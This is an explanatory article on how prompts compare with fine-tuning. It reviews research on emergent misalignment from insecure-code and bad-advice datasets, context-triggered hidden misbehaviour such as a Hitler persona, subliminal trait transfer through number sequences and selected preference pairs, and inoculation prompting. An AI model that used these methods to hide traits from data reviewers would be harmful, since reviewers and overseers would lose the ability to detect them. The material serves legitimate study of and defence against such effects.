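Applying the new matrix to the original vector (1, 0) gives (3, 1), the same product as before. The network's later computations are also the same because they start from the same numbers.

Many other matrices would also give (3, 1). Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs is the smallest, as measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it leaves vectors at right angles to a unchanged. It is also a column times a row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter, which is the smallest a developer could train. So for one question and one matrix, a rank-1 adapter can reproduce the effect of a prompt of any length.

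Real blocks have further parts, such as connections that carry the vector around the network, and the full result needs an extra vector as well as the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked this result on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers. The outputs with the context and with the patched weights agreed to about one part in a million. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to the designs of current models and tested it on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with one and four billion weights. One prompt asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the patched model gave each possible next token nearly the same score as the original model did with the prompt.

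A developer still needs the prompt, because the program must run the model with the prompt in place to calculate a′. Goldwaser and colleagues recalculated the patches for every token of the forecast. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because an ordinary model never computes ΔW.

The equivalence also holds for any text and any weights, even those of an untrained model, so it is too general to show that a model learns from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues show that, as the prompt grows token by token, the patches can be written as gradient descent, the procedure that training uses to adjust weights, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written that way. Their experiments provide better evidence, because on the straight-line tasks the patches pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning on the same examples. The experiments do not test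 whether this is also true of instructions in a language model.

### Why one patch does not fit every question

The formula for ΔW contains a, which depends on the user's question as well as the instruction. ΔW must therefore be recomputed for each question, whereas fine-tuning makes one weight change that has to work for all of them.

Suppose the instruction in the worked example always adds (0, 1) to the vector. For another question, a is (0, 1), so the correct product is W(0, 2) = (4, 2). With the patch above, the model computes (2, 1), the same product as without the instruction. The patch for this question is [[0, 2], [0, 1]]. Adding the two patches gives the correct product for both questions, but for a third question with a = (1, 1), the combined patch gives (7, 3) instead of the correct (5, 2).

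In this small example, a developer could get all three right by adding the vector (2, 1) to every product instead of changing W. That works only because the instruction shifts a by the same amount each time. In a language model, the size and direction of the shift usually depend on the question.

A single patch can still be a good approximation. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) ran Gemma 3 on a set of examples with and without an instruction and recorded the shift the instruction caused at every layer. They then calculated the single matrix and vector for each layer that most closely reproduced these shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the model with one billion weights.

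| Task | Instruction in the prompt | Fixed patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add a list of numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translate a word from Spanish to English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Translate a word from French to English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100 | 91 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |

Ten examples were enough to replace the instruction to add numbers. On capitals, the patch lost two fifths of the accuracy. Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for both translation and capitals as highly comparable with full prompting, which is fair only for translation. The patch for the invented pairs also did much worse when the questions had a different layout from the examples used to calculate it. A reader of the prompt would not expect that, because the pairs had not changed.

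### Persistence

A prompt has an effect only while it is in the input. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) notes that material in a prompt stays outside the weights, so the software has to supply it again for every query. If the rail company's software leaves "Answer in French" out of one request, the answer to an English question will probably come back in English, and a complete log will show that the instruction was missing. If the company instead distills the instruction into the weights, it will affect every conversation, including ones the company never considered, and it won't appear in any log of the prompts.

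Revising an instruction is also harder once it is in the weights. Snell and colleagues trained a model to do the right one of four tasks when the prompt contained only the task's number and the text to work on. Then they shuffled the numbers and distilled again. In one version, they trained each task only on the kind of text it normally uses. The model scored 68 per cent with the correct new numbers, but it still scored 61 per cent on a text's usual task when the number called for a different one. It had partly learned to recognise the task from the text and ignore the number.

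Mixing the texts of all four tasks in training fixed most of this. The score with wrong numbers fell to 16 per cent, while the score with correct numbers barely changed, at 70 per cent. A developer who tested only the correct numbers would not have noticed that the first attempt had failed. If the instructions had been in the prompt, the developer could have swapped four numbers in a text file.

### The same text in the prompt and in the training data

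For a given question, every prompt is equivalent to some weight change, but fine-tuning on the same text may produce a different one. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts that it could not have seen before, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Then they asked it about things that followed from the facts but were not stated in them.

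Their clearest result comes from 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, as in a statement that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In the test, the model saw a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. It got nearly every question right when its prompt contained all the descriptions, but almost none after fine-tuning.

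The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. The training data also included celebrities whose descriptions came before their names, and the model always chose those names because it had been trained to produce them at the end of a sentence. The contrast is therefore larger than it would be if fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about reversals.

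Prompting had a smaller advantage in the other tests. One used a hundred comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked for the reverse. Another used 69 pairs of statements that together imply a conclusion, such as that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. Prompting did much better than fine-tuning on these, though fine-tuning still beat chance, possibly because the model can reach some conclusions by associating words that occur near each other.

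The largest test had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Here the fine-tuned model could reverse some facts, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Prompting was still better overall, even though the prompt contained only an eighth of the articles. Prompting helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the articles. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat prompting on some questions.

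Lampinen and colleagues closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and prompting by changing the training data. They had a model read the facts in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, then added these to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the prompted one, and in many cases better. This resembles context distillation, since the model trains on what it can write when the material is in its prompt. The gap seems to depend less on whether information is in the prompt or the weights than on whether the training data includes the conclusions a model draws from the original text.

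The experiments used one family of models, now old, and many of the facts were about nonsense words, which made the prompted model less accurate too. The results still matter to anyone who reads training data to find out what a model has learned. If the prompt says that Daphne Barrington directed a film, a reader can reasonably expect the model to name her when a user asks who directed it. The reader can't count on that if the same sentence is in the fine-tuning data, even though it is just as easy to understand there.

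### What the prompt becomes inside the model

A prompt often shows a task through examples without describing it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for where models represent such a task. They gave models lists of word pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word whose partner the model had to supply. An attention layer contains many units, called heads, that work in parallel, and Todd and colleagues recorded each head's average output on these lists.

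They then shuffled the answers, so that the lists no longer showed a task, and inserted the recorded output of one head at a time. If this made the right answer more probable, the head was carrying information about the task. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, they selected the ten of 448 heads that had the strongest effect. For each task, they added the average outputs of those heads to get a single vector, which they call a function vector.

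To test the vectors, the researchers gave each model one word with no examples and added a function vector to the model's internal values. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model. They counted only questions that the model could answer with ten examples, so the figures measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about a word's meaning, adding the vector made it give the opposite about half the time.

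Hendel and colleagues published a similar finding in 2023 and called their vectors task vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that these come from the model's internal values as a whole, not from selected attention heads. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that the two methods seem to extract similar information, and that the vectors tend to be active only at particular tokens, such as the colon just before an answer.

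The task is easy to see in a list of words and their opposites, but the vector that the model computes from the list, called a function vector, is much harder to read. When Todd and colleagues translated function vectors into words, they often got words that could serve as answers to the task. But a vector built to match those words did not reproduce the full effect, so the original contained something that the words left out. Reading a soft prompt through its nearest words has the same weakness. People can still use function vectors they can't read, and can to some extent add two together to make the model do a combined task.

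A program could write out the weight changes equivalent to the instruction "Answer in French", with patches for every layer and every token of the reply. These would be no easier to read than an adapter trained on a thousand French answers. The instruction is legible because it enters the model as words. Once the model has turned those words into vectors, anyone who wants to know how they led to a particular answer has to interpret numbers, just as with fine-tuning.

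## What fine-tuning data reveals about the trained model

People who cannot interpret a model's weights may still be able to read its fine-tuning data, which is a good guide to the simple habits the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in capitalised Spanish. The model then answered other kinds of question in capitalised Spanish too. When half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, it used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. Reading a page of either dataset would have been enough to predict roughly these results.

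Since 2025, researchers have also found datasets that produce models few readers would have expected.

### What training leaves to read

Many developers also train on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question with one marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Pairs can make a developer's intention clearer than single example answers do. If the rail company pairs a short French answer with an equally short English one and marks the French one as better, a reader can see that the language mattered and the length did not. The French answers alone would not show this.

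When a model is trained by reward, the scoring rule may itself be a prompt, because developers often have another language model grade the answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, used two such graders, one that rewarded accurate answers and one that rewarded inaccurate ones. A grading prompt is as easy to read as a system prompt, but many different answers can earn a high score, and only the answers saved during training show which ones the model produced.

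Outsiders can rarely read the fine-tuning data for the best-known commercial models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, however, has released the data it used to tune its OLMo 3 models, including sets of example answers and preference pairs. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reused both sets in its experiments. The software company Databricks has published Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. Anthropic has published conversations from its early research on preferences, but not the data behind its current models. One group of researchers chose from 740,000 preference pairs in Tulu 2.5, an older published collection.

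### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

The best-known surprise from fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for the holes, and the assistant did not mention them. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

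The size of the effect depends on the questions. In the original study, about 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the researchers had selected for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a figure of 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often such a model misbehaves in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original results as strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

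Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour on the standard questions. Someone who read only the answers could not have told the teaching dataset from the harmful one. Betley and colleagues suggested that the requests mattered because they gave the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

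The teaching dataset later proved less harmless than it had seemed. Dubiński and colleagues, who include four of the original researchers, trained GPT-4.1 on it seven times. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when a note about preparing class materials surrounded the same questions. With the note, GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3 per cent.

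Fine-tuning on bad advice can cause broad misalignment, as fine-tuning on insecure code does. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the wrong sets, but not after training on the correct ones. After training on bad car maintenance advice, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to spot errors. The effect also appeared when the team trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Someone reading the grader's instructions could tell that the model was being pushed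 towards bad advice, but not that it would become malicious about other things.

### One dataset, different models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 described ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and tracking the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. Another language model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 as fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two training runs that differed only in random seed.

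| Model | Total weights, billions | Fall in run 1 | Fall in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 | no consistent effect | no consistent effect |

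The original finding replicated in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed the effect in both runs. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models were more susceptible overall. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits that pattern, since all four large models in that study became less aligned after training on the insecure code.

The length of training mattered too. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, and its alignment fell only after that. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the developer could have avoided the misbehaviour by stopping early, with the model still having learned at least 90 per cent of the task. Outsiders cannot stop GPT-4o's training at a chosen step, but a much lower learning rate (which sets the size of each change to the weights) removed about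 three quarters of the misbehaviour. The result also depends on how far the model's original training had gone before fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model saved at different points of that training on the insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer.

Even a careful reading of the complete dataset is not enough to predict the result of training. The reader would also need to know the starting weights and the training settings. With a prompt, the missing information is the model's weights.

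Mixing good data into the fine-tuning set can make misalignment harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. When they added a system prompt requesting answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rates were 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 with only 20 per cent insecure code.

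Repairing a model by further training has a similar but smaller weakness. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 and still found misaligned answers under the Python prompt, but at a rate of 0.41 per cent, low enough that most users would never see one.

### Harmless answers that add up

In later work on what they called weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues built a dataset in which each answer is harmless by itself, unlike insecure code or bad medical advice. It combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions about personal matters, whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler. The favourite composer, for instance, is Wagner. The 90 questions all ask for the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally calls itself ChatGPT and behaves well. When Dubiński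 and colleagues repeated the training and asked the models for their name in the unusual format, 31 per cent of the answers named Hitler, and 11 per cent of answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

A person who read the 90 examples together might well recognise the biography, but a filter that checked one example at a time would pass them all. Tan and colleagues found a milder case that even a reader of the whole set would probably miss. They trained GPT-4.1 on odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

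Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, went further and used only training answers that are right in their own setting. They trained four small open models on 1,000 examples about choosing animals by sex in farming and breeding, which is normal practice, and then asked the models about the treatment of men and women at work. Misaligned answers rose from between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent before training to between 29.2 and 51.1 per cent afterwards. Models trained on advice to keep and share research data gave similar advice about mobile app users' private data, and misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4 per cent to between 11.9 and 31.2 per cent.

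General safety tests barely detected the change. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent it, but adding examples of good answers about the affected subject did. Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict from training data alone whether a model will be aligned.

### What a careful reader can catch

That conclusion is stronger than Bakman and colleagues' own experiment supports. They chose farming and privacy because they expected the lessons to carry over, and they were right. They also had a model write the test questions alongside the training examples, so the two resemble each other, and rewording the questions reduced the effect without removing it. A reviewer could have raised the same concerns in advance by asking where else each habit might apply. This is harder than checking whether each answer is acceptable, but a reviewer can still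 do it by reading the training examples.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the spread of misbehaviour is predictable in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they ran each base model on the training examples and on 822 test prompts, and recorded its internal values. They then measured how far the values for each test prompt were from the average for the training examples. After training, the models tended to give more evil answers to the prompts that had been nearer to that average. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. For the untrained models, the correlation was only −0.07.

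Rewriting some datasets in a different format while keeping their content, by turning bad medical advice into computer code and insecure code into advice, cut the misbehaviour by about half on average. This suggests that bad advice is a greater danger to a chatbot in a conversational format than inside a program, and a reviewer can use that finding without access to a model's internals. The distance measure, however, requires the base model as well as the data, and it predicts which prompts will trigger misbehaviour better than it predicts how severe the misbehaviour will be.

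A reviewer can also reject a dataset without foreseeing all its effects. Finding 6,000 unrequested security holes, or recipes with poison in them, would be reason enough. Most of the datasets that cause emergent misalignment would fail an ordinary quality check. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that data people had written naturally produced broad misalignment only if the trained model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Bad data is harder to catch when it is a small part of a large collection, or when only an expert would recognise the answers as wrong.

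### Preferences hidden in numbers

Reading the fine-tuning data reveals almost nothing about the trained model in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the usual experiment, a system prompt tells a model, the teacher, to love cats. The teacher then continues thousands of number sequences. The researchers discard any reply that breaks the required format or mentions the animal, and train another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest without the system prompt. The student then tends to choose cats when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also gave the data to language models, which could not infer the animal from it.

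Hu and colleagues point out that this is context distillation, with questions that have nothing to do with the prompt. In ordinary distillation, a reader could guess the deleted instruction from the French answers it produced. Here the instruction changes the numbers only slightly, in ways that matter to the model and mean nothing to a person. (SALVE, a program that Hu and colleagues built, can often recover the instruction.)

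The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B on a million sequences from a copy of itself that favoured cats. Depending on the settings, the trained model named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. A Llama model of similar size named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training on the same sequences, and in only a few per cent afterwards. Each setting had a single run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

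Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer largely requires teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is roughly that changing a model to favour cats also shifts its probabilities for numbers, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those shifts by making the same change. In a different model, the same shifts correspond to something else. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this with vectors that make a model favour an animal when added to its internal values. Adding such a vector also helped to predict number sequences, most reliably those written by the model the vector came from. When no vector worked for an animal, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference for it was not passed on through numbers.

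Later results have weakened the requirement without removing it. Some researchers report transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Others have passed traits between model families through ordinary text, which seems to carry them more readily than numbers do. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for particular trees and colours passed between Pythia and OLMo models when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token instead of the tokens it chose.

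A student model can also fail to learn from a teacher built from the same model. Hu and colleagues found that two Llama 3 models learned very little under the standard training recipe. The same data did change the models' preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing, or trained only the embeddings. An auditor who trains a test model on a suspicious dataset and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the data is safe.

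Nor does the hidden trait need a teacher that writes anything. Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that a trait can be put into a dataset by choosing among real preference pairs. For a question x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, and an instruction s such as one to flatter the user, they compute

w = [log P(y⁺ | x, s) − log P(y⁻ | x, s)] − [log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]

The score w measures how much the instruction strengthens a model's preference for the better answer. If both answers are equally likely without the instruction and the better one is twice as likely as the other with it, w is log 2, or about 0.69. Hu and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and used them to select 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in Tulu 2.5. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, yet DPO training on them made all five models more flattering, and training on a similarly selected set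 made them more misaligned. Only one of the five models had been used to compute the scores.

Someone wrote or chose each of those answers for ordinary reasons, so a reviewer could approve every pair and still approve a dataset that trains a model to flatter. A record of which model wrote or selected the data, and with what prompt, would help, but a published dataset may not include one.

### An instruction that changes the lesson

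Inoculation prompting puts the same dependence on context to good use. Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." to every example in their training set of Spanish answers in capital letters, leaving the answers unchanged. When they removed the prompt after training, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When the added prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals.

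Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Suppose that a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 under its default prompt. The loss from that choice of language is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the added instruction already raises the probability to 0.95, the loss is about 0.05 and there is little left to reduce. The capitals are still unexpected, so the model learns those. (The probabilities are invented.)

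The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to three datasets: the insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and the odd tastes in art. When tested without the prompt, the trained models misbehaved far less than models trained on the unmodified data, and they still wrote insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misalignment for GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The prompt's meaning mattered, since a prompt that described code with subtle errors worked, while a nearly identical one that did not mention the errors failed. This probably also explains the result for the teaching dataset, in which the requests prepared the model for insecure answers.

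For a reader of training data, the result is awkward. Six thousand examples that begin by calling the assistant evil look like evidence of a terrible intention, when the developer added the words to prevent the behaviour. A copy of the dataset with the system prompts stripped out would mislead in the other direction, since the same answers without them produce a worse model. And the words may have a meaning that only the model knows. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob." then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although nobody who read that sentence in the second dataset could have known why. (A matching prompt about Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well.)

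Inoculation hides some traits instead of preventing them. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler examples with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the trained models almost never gave Hitler's name without a system prompt, but nearly every answer contained it when the training prompt was restored. Some models gave the name at substantial rates even when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. In a separate test with false answers to trivia questions, training on answers the model wrote itself cut misaligned answers under the original prompt from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent.

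One of their test prompts closely matches the sentence about offending politically correct people that xAI partly blamed for Grok's posts in July 2025. Under this prompt, a GPT-4.1 model inoculated during training on insecure code gave misaligned answers especially often. The original GPT-4.1 and one trained on secure code did not. The experiment doesn't reveal how xAI trained Grok, but it shows that a provocative line can be harmless with one set of weights and dangerous with another, as Bicking's remark about other companies' models implied.

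### Bad examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can stand in for fine-tuning, and in some models they cause the same surprises. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight examples of risky financial advice, or of dangerous advice about extreme sports, into the prompt of Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked it 64 questions, many of them about other things. The rate of misaligned replies stayed below 1 per cent when the advice appeared as documents to consult, but was about 30 percentage points higher when the same advice appeared as the assistant's answers to earlier questions.

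The advice was therefore not enough unless the model treated it as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues told the model to follow the documents' style, the rate in one test rose from zero to 68 per cent. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for the financial examples, and several other current models showed none. Earlier work that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found rates of 2 to 17 per cent with medical and security examples in the prompt, and zero with insecure code, the dataset that started the research on fine-tuning.

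A person who reads eight bad financial tips would not expect the model to give a hostile answer about philosophy, whether the tips are in a prompt log or a training file, so prompts have no advantage here. An explicit instruction is easier to interpret than examples in either place, and its effects also seem to spread differently across topics. When Li and colleagues prompted models to be evil, they found no relation between how evil an answer was and how close the question was to the harmful training data.

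Once an investigator suspects a cause, it is easier to test in a prompt than in training data. An investigator who suspects the eight tips can delete them and ask the philosophy question again within seconds. To run the same test on 6,000 training examples, the developer has to retrain the model without them, from the same starting weights and with the same settings. This has to be done more than once, because Schreiber and Goldstein's table shows that a change of random seed alone can decide whether the misbehaviour appears.

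## Describing a training dataset by the prompt that fits it

A developer who can't predict what a model will learn from a dataset can look for a system prompt that has much the same effect as training on that dataset. The search tries different prompts, without changing the weights, and keeps the one under which the original model gives the highest probability to the answers in the data. If the data is a thousand French replies to English questions, "Answer in French" should score well, and anyone who reads that prompt can see the main thing a model would learn from the data.

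Fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to lower the average of −log p_θ(y | x, s) over the dataset, while keeping the prompt s at its default. The prompt search tries to lower the same loss by varying s, with the weights fixed at their original values, θ₀. A prompt that lowers the loss nearly as much as fine-tuning does may therefore serve as a readable approximation of the weight change.

### An early version

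*iPrompt* (Singh, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used such a search to explain datasets. GPT-J reads a few examples, such as "2 5" followed by "7", and writes several short instructions that might account for them. The program ranks the instructions by the probability GPT-J assigns to the right answers when prompted with each one. It then cuts the best ones off at a random point, has GPT-J write new endings, and repeats the process. For example, it might cut "Sum in order" to "Sum", which GPT-J might then complete as "Sum the numbers".

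On a collection of arithmetic datasets, the program's top-ranked prompt contained a keyword for the right operation 60 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for AutoPrompt. On two collections of language tasks, the figures were 37 and 28 per cent, compared with 7 and 8 per cent for AutoPrompt. The wording was rough but easy to recognise, as in "Input number and return its square". Using a model trained on scientific text, the program also compared toxic and harmless chemical compounds, and its top prompt mentioned toxicity in about two thirds of runs.

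The method works only if the model can do the task. If GPT-J gets the sums wrong even when told to add, the correct instruction doesn't make the right answers more probable, so the program doesn't favor it. Singh and colleagues found that this limited the results on many of their tasks. Even a prompt that works well may not describe the task. "To summarize this review!" led GPT-3 to sort film reviews into positive and negative more accurately than any of the human-written prompts with the same answer words, although it doesn't mention sorting or opinions.

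### Why the data points back to its prompt

A person could have worked out the addition rule by reading the examples. Hu and colleagues wanted to describe data that people cannot interpret, such as the number sequences that a model writes when its system prompt tells it to love cats. They first proved that, in principle, the search has the right target.

Suppose a model with weights θ₀ wrote the answers under a system prompt s*. For any other prompt s, the loss on one answer splits into two parts:

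−log p_θ₀(y | x, s) = −log p_θ₀(y | x, s*) + log [ p_θ₀(y | x, s*) / p_θ₀(y | x, s) ]

Averaged over the answers that the model gives under s*, the first part is the entropy H, which measures how unpredictable those answers are. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the earlier sections. The expected loss is therefore

L(s) = average over x of [ H( p_θ₀(y | x, s*) ) + KL( p_θ₀(y | x, s*) ‖ p_θ₀(y | x, s) ) ]

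The entropy doesn't depend on s, so the search can't change it. The divergence is never negative and is zero when s = s*. Therefore, no prompt can have a lower expected loss than the one that produced the data.

For example, suppose the next digit in a sequence can only be 7 or 3, and the cat prompt gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The cat prompt's expected loss is 0.673. A prompt that gives each digit a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and the difference of 0.020 is the divergence. A prompt that gives 7 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.984 because it gives 3 too low a probability. Another prompt can match the cat prompt's loss only if it gives the same probabilities.

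Hu and colleagues also show that s* is almost certainly the only prompt with the lowest loss. They extend a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, which implies that two different texts almost never produce exactly the same internal state in a transformer. In practice, 10,000 examples may be too few to distinguish "You love cats" from "You adore cats", even though their losses differ in theory. The theorem also does not determine how the other prompts rank, so a gibberish string could fit almost as well as the original prompt while a fair paraphrase fits worse. The real datasets also depart from the assumptions, because the models' usual sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens and the researchers discard badly formatted replies.

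### How SALVE works

Search-Aided Latent Verbalization (SALVE) first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the dataset, placed where a system prompt would go. With the vectors in place, it prompts the model to reply with only its system prompt. The reply is the model's attempt to put the vectors into words.

A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence even when the prompt consists of words. In this case the model often gave a stock line such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeated the request. SALVE therefore checks each sentence against the data as it builds the text:

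1. For each of the four best partial prompts so far, the model writes 16 possible next sentences.
2. The program puts each of the 64 resulting texts in the system prompt, without the vectors, and measures the loss on 256 training examples.
3. It keeps the four texts with the lowest loss and starts again, for 12 rounds.

The method returns the text with the lowest loss from any round. It can work sentence by sentence because the loss of a prompt's opening generally predicts the loss of the whole prompt. Since the score depends only on the words, a sentence the model made up is unlikely to be kept unless it helps predict the data.

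### The animal experiment

Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct system prompts that told it to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and collected 10,000 number sequences for each animal. They ran SALVE and several other search methods five times on each dataset. The table shows the average loss on sequences not used in the search, and how much of the gap between no prompt and the original prompt each method closed. It also shows how many runs produced a prompt that named the animal, and how often the model chose that animal as its favourite when given the prompt.

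| System prompt | Loss | Share of gap closed | Runs naming the animal | Animal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% | | 4% |
| Original | 0.410 | 100% | | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 0.470 | 47% | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | none | 0 of 20 | 9% |

GBDA learns how probable each token should be at each position in the prompt, then samples from those probabilities. Its strings lowered the loss by 0.071 out of a possible 0.113 (63 per cent) but never named the animal. SALVE's prompts lowered it by 0.086 (76 per cent) and named the animal in nearly every run. LARGO, the method that SALVE builds on, had a loss only 0.003 lower than GBDA's, yet its prompts named the animal in seven runs. A prompt that fits well is therefore not necessarily informative,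 because the loss measures only how well the model predicts numbers, and many texts improve those predictions. GBDA's best string for the cat data contains "Animals" and "loving", but a reader would be unlikely to recognise them as the important words.

SALVE's prompts are readable mainly because the model writes the candidates as sentences when asked to state the soft prompt. GBDA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient choose tokens for their effect on the loss. When Hu and colleagues added a reward for natural text to both methods, the strings became more fluent but fitted the data worse, and they still never named the animal. Fluent prompts can also mislead. LARGO's best prompt for the owl data is easy to understand, but it describes an enthusiast for "Bumblebee like birds", so a reader would misidentify the animal.

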